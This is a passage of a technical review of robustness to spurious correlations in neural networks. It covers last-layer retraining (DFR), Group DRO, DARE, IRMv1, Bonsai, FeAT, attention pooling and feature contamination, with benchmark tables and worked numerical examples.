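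They report that training on a 10% subset of Waterbirds raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. But Waterbirds has an easy spurious feature, so it is not a demanding test of the assumption. On the hard staircase data, examples with low early losses could have either easy core features or easy spurious ones, and the first network would then learn a mixture of both.

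## Evidence that the learned features are good enough

Methods that search the training data for minority examples go on to train a second network. If the first network already represents the core feature, fitting a new last layer on a small balanced dataset should be enough.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022. They train a network by ERM without group labels, freeze it, and replace its last layer with a logistic regression trained on a group-balanced subset of the validation set, the same procedure that is used to measure decoded accuracy. This subset is small compared with the number of features in the representation, so they add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting they tune.

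"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" compares DFR with Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and it needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | DFR | Group DRO | Average: ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
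|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

Refitting one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets, because the spurious feature helps prediction on data like the training data.

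The comparison is not quite even, because DFR fits weights to the validation set, whereas Group DRO uses it only to choose settings. But DFR needs group labels for far fewer examples. Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the same labels in the same way as DFR, reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. Training a whole network on a balanced subset of the training data gave 89.1% and 85.6%, so DFR did better by learning its features from all the data and using balanced data only for the last step.

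### Core features at high correlation

To see how the correlation affects the features, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different agreement rates. They tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.50 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
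| p = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| p = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised birds on a grey background almost equally well at every p, even when the training set contained no minority examples. Tests that blank out a feature can underestimate what a network has learned, but this cannot explain the high scores, because the grey background is the same for every bird and so cannot help tell them apart. The network's output for a Waterbirds image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles network B in the earlier example, which outputs c + 3s.

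These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have learned a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without pretraining, on the kind of joined images Shah and colleagues used. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1. The core feature was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset.

At p = 1, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, in line with Shah and colleagues' result. But a new linear classifier could still decode the core feature with high accuracy on every dataset except cars and trucks. At p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, decoded accuracy was close to the ceiling on all three. A model can therefore rely completely on the digit even when its representation contains information about the other half of the image.

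Refitting the last layer has limits on ImageNet. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, a ResNet-50 followed the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore came from the earlier layers, which refitting leaves frozen.

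### Standard and group-robust training compared

If Group DRO works by teaching a network better core features, it should keep its advantage over standard training after both networks get a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on the four standard benchmarks, the chest X-rays with drains, and FMOW, a collection of satellite images in which the task is to identify land use and the spurious feature is the region of the world.

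On Waterbirds, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After refitting, Group DRO had 90.0% and ERM had 91.1%. Two simpler methods, which give more weight to small groups or small classes during training, also lost most of their advantage over ERM. After refitting, no method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points on any dataset. Izmailov and colleagues had tuned Group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy, so tuning cannot explain why ERM did so well.

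Refitting did not improve the best Group DRO networks, which already weighted their features almost optimally. The exception was the satellite images, where the validation and test images are more recent than the training images. Networks from late in Group DRO training often had poor worst-group accuracy, but refitting improved many of them considerably. Longer training had apparently increased the weight on the spurious feature without removing the core feature from the representation.

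### Pretraining, architecture and regularisation

Much of the decoded accuracy on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the other layers on Waterbirds first raised this to only 92.9%. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning.

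The other datasets are better evidence about ERM. Training on them improved decoded accuracy for every network tested. On CelebA, the best result rose from 88.3% to 92.2%. The satellite images and X-rays are especially informative because they look so different from ImageNet photographs that a network cannot simply reuse its old features.

Pretraining still matters on most of these datasets. A ResNet-50 trained from random starting weights did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat worse than pretrained networks on CelebA. Pretraining with labels worked best, but methods that learn from unlabelled images came close.

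Izmailov and colleagues also compared many architectures, training 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. Except on the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. The relation was much less clear before refitting. On Waterbirds, for instance, many networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20% despite differing in average accuracy. Networks that were better at the ordinary task had better core features, but their worst-group accuracy often didn't reflect this until the last layer was refitted. Vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend.

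Weight decay affected the last layer more than the features. On CelebA, networks trained without it had a worst-group accuracy about 5 points lower than those trained with the best setting, but the highest accuracy after last-layer refitting. Puli and colleagues found that weight decay helped on the same dataset, and that benefit may therefore also come mainly from a better-weighted last layer. Weight decay seemed to improve the features only on the satellite images.

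Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, had mixed effects. Blending pairs of images helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered the refitted accuracy on satellite images from 42% to 30%. Erasing random blocks hurt performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which would encourage the network to use the background. Their evidence for this is weak. A new classifier decoded the background with 91.8% accuracy after erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

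### A last layer fitted to the target domain

DFR assumes that the groups are known and that only their proportions change. In domain generalisation, the new data can look completely different. A network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then have to classify sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether ERM features are good enough for this harder problem.

In one experiment, a pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned by ERM on all domains but one, and its features were frozen. A new linear classifier was then fitted to those features using labelled examples from every domain, including the held-out one, and tested on other examples from the held-out domain. For comparison, a whole network was trained on all the domains.

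The new classifier was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It was usually about as accurate as the network trained on all the domains and sometimes more accurate, though it was about 5 points worse on a few domains. A classifier fitted to the original ImageNet features was not reliably accurate, so training on the other domains had made the features more useful for the new one, unlike on Waterbirds, where most of the features' usefulness came from pretraining.

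Rosenfeld and colleagues call their procedure "cheating" because it uses labelled examples from the target domain, which are unavailable in domain generalisation. The result shows that a good linear classifier on ERM's features exists, but not that anyone could find it using only the training domains. Its performance is a lower limit on what the features permit, since a nonlinear classifier might do better.

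It is also weak evidence about whether the features are core features. A classifier fitted to labelled sketches can use anything that predicts the label in sketches, including cues that would fail in another domain. DFR is a stricter test of this because its balanced data make the known spurious feature useless for predicting the label.

### Domain-adjusted regression

To find a better classifier without target labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE). It treats each domain as a different distortion of the same underlying features. For two classes, the model is

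ε = ε₀ + b_e

x = A_e · ε

log-odds of y = 1: β* · ε

Here ε is the vector of underlying features, b_e is its mean in domain e, ε₀ is the variation around that mean, and x is the network's frozen representation. The weights β* are the same in every domain, but the matrix A_e can differ.

DARE undoes the distortion by whitening, which rescales each domain's features so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. If μ_e and Σ_e are the mean and covariance of x in domain e, DARE finds the weights β that

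minimise Σₑ average of ℓ(βᵀ Σ_e^(−1/2) x, y)

subject to: βᵀ Σ_e^(−1/2) μ_e gives every class the same probability, for each e

As an invented example, suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in photographs and 4 in cartoons, and that β* = 1. The best weight on the raw feature is 1 for photographs and 0.25 for cartoons, so no single weight is best for both. After whitening, a weight of 1 is best for both.

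The correct scaling for sketches is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training domains' scalings, which here is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. If the standard deviation in sketches is 2, the correct scaling is 0.5, so the output is 25% too large but has the right sign.

The mean of the new domain is also unknown, so the constraint stops the classifier from using directions in which the training means vary. IRM, by contrast, discards unstable features even if rescaling would make them usable.

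For regression with unlimited data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the solution is β* with those directions removed. They then consider an adversary who chooses the test domain. If the size of the new mean is at most ρ, the largest excess squared error, measured against the true log-odds, is

(1 + ρ²) · (‖β*‖² + 2B · ‖β*_kept‖ · ‖β*_removed‖)

where B limits how far errors in the guessed scaling can mix the kept and removed directions. They prove that no other linear predictor has a lower worst case under their assumptions.

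This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because when B is 0, the formula reduces to (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², the same worst-case error as a predictor that always outputs zero. This happens because the assumptions allow guesses almost bad enough to make the kept features useless. The proof also requires the distortions to share part of their structure across domains.

A second theorem shows that if the training domains differ only within r directions, DARE finds the best worst-case predictor once it has r domains with linearly independent means. It also shows that with fewer domains, DARE's excess error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number, if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Earlier analyses of invariant prediction showed only that a method finds the right predictor once the number of domains passes a threshold.

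On four benchmarks, each method fitted a linear predictor to the same frozen ERM features. Each figure below is the average of the accuracies that Rosenfeld and colleagues report for the individual target domains.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

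DARE gained at most about 3 points over ERM, far less than the 10 to 15 points possible with target labels. Whitening made the best classifiers for different domains more alike. On VLCS, their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) rose from 0.27 to 0.65. But accuracy on VLCS did not improve, so similar classifiers across domains do not guarantee better predictions in a new domain.

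IRM beat ERM on most DomainNet domains here, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found IRM much worse than ERM when training whole networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that when methods like IRM help, it is probably because they produce a better linear classifier.

### Why a new last layer helps

Qiu and colleagues attribute the success of last-layer retraining mainly to smaller weights on the spurious neurons. This is easiest to picture when separate neurons encode the core and spurious features, but refitting can also work when each neuron encodes both. Suppose c represents the bird and s the background, and two neurons, h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s, respond equally strongly to each. The last layer 2h₁ − h₂ outputs c + 3s, which always follows the background. Replacing it with h₁ + h₂ gives 2c, which ignores the background. The core and spurious features only have to lie in different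 directions, so the weak evidence for separate neurons in image networks does not undermine the explanation.

The log-odds rule shows why the new data should be balanced. Suppose the representation identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time and the background 100% of the time, with independent errors. Logistic regression then gives the bird a weight of 2.20 and the background a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the agreement rate in the held-out data.

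| Held-out p | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer on held-out data helped even when the data had the same correlation as the training set, and they called the improvement a "free lunch". By the reasoning above, this should not have helped, because the best last layer would again rely on the background.

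### Two explanations that failed

In a paper published in December 2025, Hill and colleagues investigated this improvement, which seemed to have no drawback. They first suspected that it came from a difference between training images and held-out ones. Late in training, the representations of all training examples in a class can converge to a single point, their mean, an effect called neural collapse. Majority examples would dominate that mean and bias the last layer. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a last layer fitted to them might find the maximum-margin classifier, which earlier work had linked to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

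To test the first part, they measured

NC₁ = (1/k) · tr(Σ_A Σ_R†)

where k is the number of classes, Σ_A is the covariance within classes, Σ_R is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse (an inverse that also exists for singular matrices). The measure tends to zero as the classes collapse. Computing it exactly would have taken about 150 GiB of memory for a ResNet-50, so they estimated it with random vectors, which took about 2.3 MiB.

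NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four standard benchmarks, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten. Neural collapse is therefore unlikely to explain why the original last layer is biased.

The evidence did not support the margin explanation either. Refitting approached the maximum-margin classifier slowly and was still some distance from it after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy. The correlation between the two was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds, between 0.46 and 0.53 in CelebA, and close to zero in CivilComments. These figures come from only three random seeds, but none shows the strong relation we would expect if the margin explanation were right.

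### The effect of group balance

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of the training and held-out data separately. They set the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, these ratios correspond to p = 0.95, 0.91, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.5. The ERM baseline also trained on the held-out examples, so any advantage of refitting could not be due to extra data.

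Refitting substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and lowered it when they were less balanced. Hill and colleagues also calculated the correlation between worst-group accuracy after ERM and after refitting for each held-out ratio.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Range over held-out ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
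| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The direct comparisons are stronger evidence than these correlations, which show that the two accuracies rise and fall together but not why. The weaker results on CelebA and MultiNLI may be due to how Hill and colleagues define minority groups. Their data table lists men as the minority in both hair-colour classes of CelebA, and pairs with a negation word as the minority in all three classes of MultiNLI. If both hair-colour classes contain the same share of men, gender doesn't help predict hair colour. Changing the ratio then changes the group sizes but not the spurious correlation.

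Balancing the groups equally is not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, and other work by Qiao and colleagues found that the best balance for this dataset gives the majority groups more weight.

The same pattern held at the benchmarks' natural proportions. Refitting on data with the training set's proportions either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA were similar for a Swin Transformer, so they do not depend on using a convolutional network.

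Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gain from refitting without extra data or labels to two details of the experiments. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, where p is about 0.5 instead of 0.95. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with the smaller class sampled more often, which can sharply reduce ERM's worst-group accuracy on these datasets, so refitting was compared with a weak baseline.

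Balancing the classes can also partly balance the groups. In CelebA's training set, blond men make up 0.9% of the images, but they account for 2.9% of the total weight if blond and non-blond people count equally. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further. It gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

β_y · exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ)

where β_y corrects for the size of the class, p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that p = 0.95 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on majority examples and 0.1 on minority examples. At γ = 3.7, each minority example counts about 19 times as much as a majority example, so the two groups have equal total weight. AFR therefore needs no group labels to fit the last layer, but it does need the original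 network's mistakes to reveal the minority.

Refitting could also repair damage from poor class balancing. On CelebA, giving more weight to the smaller class during ERM led to very low worst-group accuracy. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes raised it to within one standard deviation of the best ERM result, so the frozen layers still contained the useful features.

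## Where the learned features fall short

A refitted last layer can use only the information that the frozen layers pass to it. Chen and colleagues argue that this can be a bottleneck, because methods that build on a network trained by ERM rarely make up for core features that ERM learned poorly. Their main example of such a method is IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation.

### The penalty in IRMv1

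Enforcing IRM's requirement exactly, with one classifier optimal in every training environment, means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. If Lₑ(f) is the average loss of network f in environment e, IRMv1 minimises

Σₑ [Lₑ(f) + λ · Cₑ²], where Cₑ is the derivative of Lₑ(w · f) with respect to w at w = 1

The number w multiplies all of the network's outputs. When Cₑ is negative, scaling the outputs up would lower the loss in environment e, and when it is positive, scaling them down would. For the logistic loss, Cₑ is minus the average of m · g(m), where m is an example's margin and g(m) is its pull on the weights.

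On ColoredMNIST, with digit and colour reduced to one bit each, the ERM solution gives the digit a weight of 1.10 and the colour a weight of 1.73. Its outputs are underconfident in the environment where the colour is right 90% of the time (C = −0.058) and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time (C = +0.058). A predictor that gives the digit a weight of 1.10 and the colour a weight of 0 has no penalty in either environment, because the digit is equally reliable in both.

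A network that always outputs zero also has no penalty, since multiplying zero by w changes nothing. This can trap networks that start with small weights. If such a network uses only the digit, the penalty rises as the digit's weight increases from zero, and returns to zero only when the weight reaches 1.10. When λ exceeds about 16, the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss at some point before 1.10, and gradient descent stops there. Chen and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 to 100,000.

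### What IRMv1 does to features

Chen and colleagues prove three results about IRMv1, using the same two-layer convolutional network and two-feature data as in their analysis of ERM.

Theorem 4.2 covers training from scratch. It assumes a strong penalty, small starting weights, little noise and a sufficiently wide network, and allows any number of environments. With high probability, training drives the penalty close to zero while the network learns almost nothing about either feature.

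Proposition 4.3 covers a network that ERM has trained until its weights stopped changing. With a linear activation function and enough data, the next step of IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. The same happens in the one-bit version of ColoredMNIST, where a step on the penalty from the ERM solution raises the digit's weight and lowers the colour's weight about twice as fast.

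By Corollary 4.4, if a network has learned the spurious feature but almost nothing about the core feature, the next step of IRMv1 further weakens the core feature. The proofs of the proposition and the corollary use only the two environments of the original ColoredMNIST, and both results describe a single step.

The corollary also seems too broad. It only requires the spurious weight to be of constant size, but in the one-bit version the exact size matters. When λ is large and the digit's weight is zero, the penalty pushes the digit's weight down if the colour's weight is below about 1.56, mainly because shrinking all the outputs is the easiest way to reduce the penalty. Above 1.56, the penalty pushes the digit's weight up. ERM on colour alone would bring the colour's weight to 1.73, so a network that has fully learned the colour could still gain from IRMv1, at least if the digit is available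 to it as a ready-made input.

Experiments support the broader claim that such methods depend on earlier training. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods for generalizing to new distributions on ColoredMNIST, including IRMv1 and spectral decoupling. They trained each network with ERM for between 0 and 250 epochs before applying the method. Without any ERM training, all nine methods failed at every penalty strength, even though the experimenters chose the stopping point with the best test accuracy. Too much ERM training could lower the final accuracy by more than 20 points.

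The penalties did not preserve a good solution either. When six of the methods started from a network trained on colourless digits, further training shifted it towards relying on colour, even at the largest penalty in the search range. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou conclude that the penalties are too strong to optimise reliably but too weak to enforce their constraints.

### Bonsai

Their remedy, an algorithm called Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai for short, is to build a representation that contains many useful features before applying any penalty.

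1. Train a network by ERM, stopping when it begins to overfit.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses.
4. Split the examples again according to the new network's mistakes, add the two new groups to the collection, and repeat step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
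5. Train one final network with a shared representation and a separate linear classifier for each earlier network, so that each classifier reproduces that network's predictions.

ColoredMNIST shows why step 3 leads to a new feature. If the first network follows the colour, then colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one group and incorrectly for every image in the other. A second network that relied on colour would therefore get every image in one of the groups wrong. The digit predicts the label correctly for about 75% of the images in both groups, so a network that uses the digit has a much lower loss on its worse group.

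Starting from Bonsai's representation instead of an ERM network raised the test accuracy of spectral decoupling from 65.5% to 69.8%. The accuracy of V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, rose only from 69.3% to 70.3%, and that of IRMv1 fell from 68.9% to 66.5%. All three methods scored between 49% and 54% when trained from random weights.

### Feature Augmented Training

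Chen and colleagues object that Bonsai takes a lot of computation and can lose useful features, because it trains separate networks and merges them only at the end. Their alternative, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps improving a single representation φ. After an initial round of ERM, each round k has four steps.

1. Put the examples that the latest classifier got wrong into an augmentation set and those it got right into a retention set.
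2. Attach a new last layer w_k with random weights.
3. Train φ and w_k to minimise the sum of two terms: the largest loss of the new classifier on any augmentation set, and λ times the loss of each old classifier on its own retention set.
4. Stop if the network can no longer learn new features without damaging the old ones. Otherwise, start another round.

The whole training set also counts as an augmentation set. The retention term keeps φ from discarding features that the earlier classifiers depend on. The final model's last layer is the average of the last layers from all rounds. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues used a lighter version that stores only the latest sets and classifier. It took 101 minutes on a dataset of tissue images, compared with 56 for ERM and 215 for Bonsai.

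Chen and colleagues tracked the rounds on the original ColoredMNIST, where colour is the better cue, and on a modified version, where the digit is the better cue. Retention accuracy is the accuracy on the examples whose features the network is supposed to keep.

| Version | Round | Training accuracy | Retention accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| Original | 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
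| Original | 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |
| Modified | 1 | 88.6% | – | 73.5% |
| Modified | 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 17.3% |
| Modified | 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 85.4% |
| Modified | 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 12.5% |

The classifier alternates between the two cues. On the modified version, it switches from the digit to the colour in round 2 and back to the digit in round 3, which it now recognises much better than the ERM classifier did.

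Chen and colleagues therefore stop when training and retention accuracy add up to less than 130%. This rule rejects round 3 on the original version, where the sum is 128.8%, and accepts round 3 on the modified version, where it is 134.1%. The sums for the harmful round and the helpful one differ by only about 5 points, so the threshold may not transfer to other datasets.

### How much of the shortfall comes from the features

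Chen and colleagues compared representations by freezing them and training only the last layer with a range of methods for new distributions. The table includes Fishr, which penalises differences in gradient variance between environments. The oracle indicates the accuracy attainable without the spurious correlation.

| Version | Method | ERM features | Bonsai features | FeAT features | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
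| Original | IRMv1 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Original | V-REx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Original | Fishr | 67.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Modified | IRMv1 | 73.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 86.6% |
| Modified | V-REx | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Modified | Fishr | 82.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

Replacing the ERM features with FeAT features raises IRMv1's accuracy on the original version by almost 11 points. Chen and colleagues take such gains as evidence that ERM did not learn the digit well enough. But Fishr reaches 67.7% with the same frozen ERM features, so a linear classifier at least that good exists and IRMv1 failed to find it. The ERM features can account for at most about 4 points of the shortfall from the oracle. Most of IRMv1's gain therefore comes from making a good last layer easier to find.

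The modified version gives a similar result. Plain ERM on frozen ERM features scores 73.8%, nearly 13 points below the oracle, and Fishr recovers more than 8 of those points by changing only the last layer. So much of that gap comes from how the last layer weights the features. FeAT features add another 2 to 3 points at best.

The case for a bottleneck is even weaker on natural data. Chen and colleagues used six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark collection of realistic distribution shifts. The six are CivilComments, the satellite images of FMoW, tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17), wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), product reviews by new customers (Amazon), and a set of cell images. They measured decoded accuracy with deep feature reweighting, which did not converge on the cell images, and separately trained the networks by ERM starting from each representation.

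| Dataset and measure | Decoded, ERM | Decoded, FeAT | ERM from ERM features | ERM from FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 95.14% | 95.28% | 74.30% | 77.80% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 77.34% | 77.34% | 55.53% | 68.11% |
| FMoW, worst region | 41.96% | 43.54% | 33.58% | 33.13% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 23.15 | 23.54 | 28.22 | 28.47 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile customer | 48.00% | 49.33% | 51.11% | 52.89% |

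FeAT raised the decoded score by less than 2 points on every dataset. The largest gain, 1.58 points on FMoW, is smaller than the standard deviation of the ERM result over three runs (1.90 points). On CivilComments, starting from FeAT features raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points but did not change decoded accuracy. ERM's representation evidently contained the core information already, and FeAT helped the network use it. A new classifier also became less accurate at decoding the demographic group, falling from 82.2% to 79.6%, so FeAT may have weakened the spurious feature instead of strengthening the core one.

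These results do not prove that ERM learned every useful feature, since FeAT might have missed the same ones. The decoded accuracy of 43.5% on FMoW leaves plenty of room for better features, but the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

The decoded scores on iWildCam and Amazon are also unreliable. They are lower than the ERM networks' own scores, although a well-fitted new classifier should usually do at least as well. Chen and colleagues had to write a new fitting procedure for these two datasets after the standard one failed to converge. On both datasets and on Camelyon17, the new classifier also learned from labelled target data, so it could use features that help only on the target data.

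### Information lost in pooling

Part of the shortfall may arise between the features and the last layer. The final convolutional layer of an image network produces feature maps. Each map is a grid of activations that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Most convolutional networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average, so the last layer receives only these averages.

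Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that this step mixes core and spurious information that was still separate in the maps. For example, suppose a feature map has an activation of 0.8 at the bird and 0.4 in the background for one image, and the reverse for another. Both average 0.6, so the last layer cannot tell the two images apart from this map alone.

To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang replace one part of an image with the same part of another image and record how much the network's output changes. If E_core is the change from replacing the core part and E_spu the change from replacing the spurious part, both measured as sums of absolute differences, the core effect percentage (CEP) is

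CEP = average of E_core/(E_core + E_spu) × 100%

The CEP ranges from 0% for a network that responds only to the spurious feature to 100% for one that responds only to the core feature. Chew and Wang applied the measure to images that join a photograph (the core feature) to a handwritten digit (the spurious feature). The CEP was often near 50% for whole feature maps, but usually close to 0% or 100% at individual positions within a map. The same map responded to both the photograph and the digit, but in different places.

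They then compared ways of retraining the end of the network on balanced data. Their own method, deep attention reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted average. A small attention module calculates the weights separately for each image, so it can give low weight to the positions that contain the digit.

| Network | CEP of the prediction |
|---|---|
| ERM on data without the correlation | 95.6% |
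| ERM | 69.9% |
| ERM, new last layer | 81.6% |
| ERM, extra fully connected layer and new last layer | 83.0% |
| ERM, retrained final convolutional layer and new last layer | 85.7% |
| ERM, attention pooling and new last layer | 95.2% |

If 95.6% is the attainable level, refitting the last layer closed a little under half of the gap and attention pooling closed almost all of it. Extra capacity alone does not explain the difference, because retraining the final convolutional layer adjusts more weights than DAR.

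A last layer can separate two features even when individual neurons mix them, as the earlier example with h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s showed. Separation is harder when the digit and the photograph vary along many of the same directions. Averaging adds their contributions, and the last layer then cannot cancel the digit without also losing some of the photograph. Attention pooling can remove the digit before the addition. In such cases, low decoded accuracy does not imply that the convolutional layers failed to learn the core feature.

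The effect on accuracy is smaller than the effect on CEP. Chew and Wang trained ResNet-18s from random weights on six image benchmarks. On minority groups, DAR was 1.2 to 4.0 points more accurate than refitting the last layer alone. On the joined images, ERM scored 67.5%, refitting 75.6% and DAR 79.0%. On Waterbirds, the scores were 67.4%, 73.3% and 74.6%, so even DAR was far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by refitting a pretrained network. On coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels, DAR was no better than refitting.

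### Feature contamination

All of these accounts attribute failures on new data to features that predict the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also pick up background features that have no correlation with the label (p = 0.5) while learning core features, and can fail when those background features change.

The first experiment used CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions, whose accuracy holds up unusually well on new distributions. A second network, the student, had the same architecture as CLIP's image network but started from random weights. It was trained to reproduce CLIP's representations of each benchmark's training images by minimising the distance between the two networks' outputs. A linear classifier was then fitted to each network's representations using the same training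 data, and both classifiers were tested on new distributions. The experiments covered six pretrained models and eight datasets.

The students came close to the pretrained networks on data like the training data but fell far behind on new distributions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how much better each network did on new distributions than standard networks that were equally accurate on data like the training data. On the ImageNet-based datasets, the students closed only about half of the gap between standard and pretrained networks. They did even worse on iWildCam and on DomainNet, which contains images in different styles. Good features were therefore hard to learn even when the students had them as explicit training targets.

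The experiment shows that good targets are not enough, but it does not exclude spurious correlations as a cause of the gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because any correlations in CLIP's representation should affect both networks similarly. But the student matches CLIP only on the training images, where the background may help to predict the parts of CLIP's representation that describe the animal. The student can learn to produce the "cow" part from green grass, even if CLIP produces it from the cow.

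The theory does exclude them. Each input is a sum of perpendicular feature directions v_j:

x = Σ_core y · z_j · v_j + Σ_background z_j · v_j

The core features change sign with the label y, but the background features do not. All strengths z_j are independent of the label and lie between 0 and 1 in training. On the new distribution, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. A two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights learns from the training data by SGD with weight decay and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

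The problem begins because ReLU neurons specialise. Theorem 4.1 states that after enough steps, a constant fraction of the neurons respond to almost every example of one class and almost none of the other. An inactive neuron receives no gradient. The push on its weight for background feature j is therefore roughly proportional to

½ · (r_own − r_other) · average of z_j

where r_own and r_other are the shares of examples that activate the neuron in its own class and in the other one. If these are 95% and 5% and the average strength is 0.5, the result is 0.225. In a linear network every neuron responds to every example, so the two shares are equal and the push is zero.

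Theorem 4.2 proves that the neurons therefore accumulate background features along with core features, and Theorem 4.4 proves that linear networks do not. Theorem 4.3 shows that the training loss tends to zero while the loss on the new distribution stays roughly constant.

Two neurons are enough to see the damage. Let one respond to each class, and let the background contribute b to both:

f = ReLU(y + b) − ReLU(−y + b)

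For an example with y = +1, the output is 1.8 at b = 0.8, 0.2 at b = −0.8 and 0 at b = −1.2. The changed background switches off the neuron that detects the core feature. Without the ReLUs, the background would cancel out and the output would be 2y for every b.

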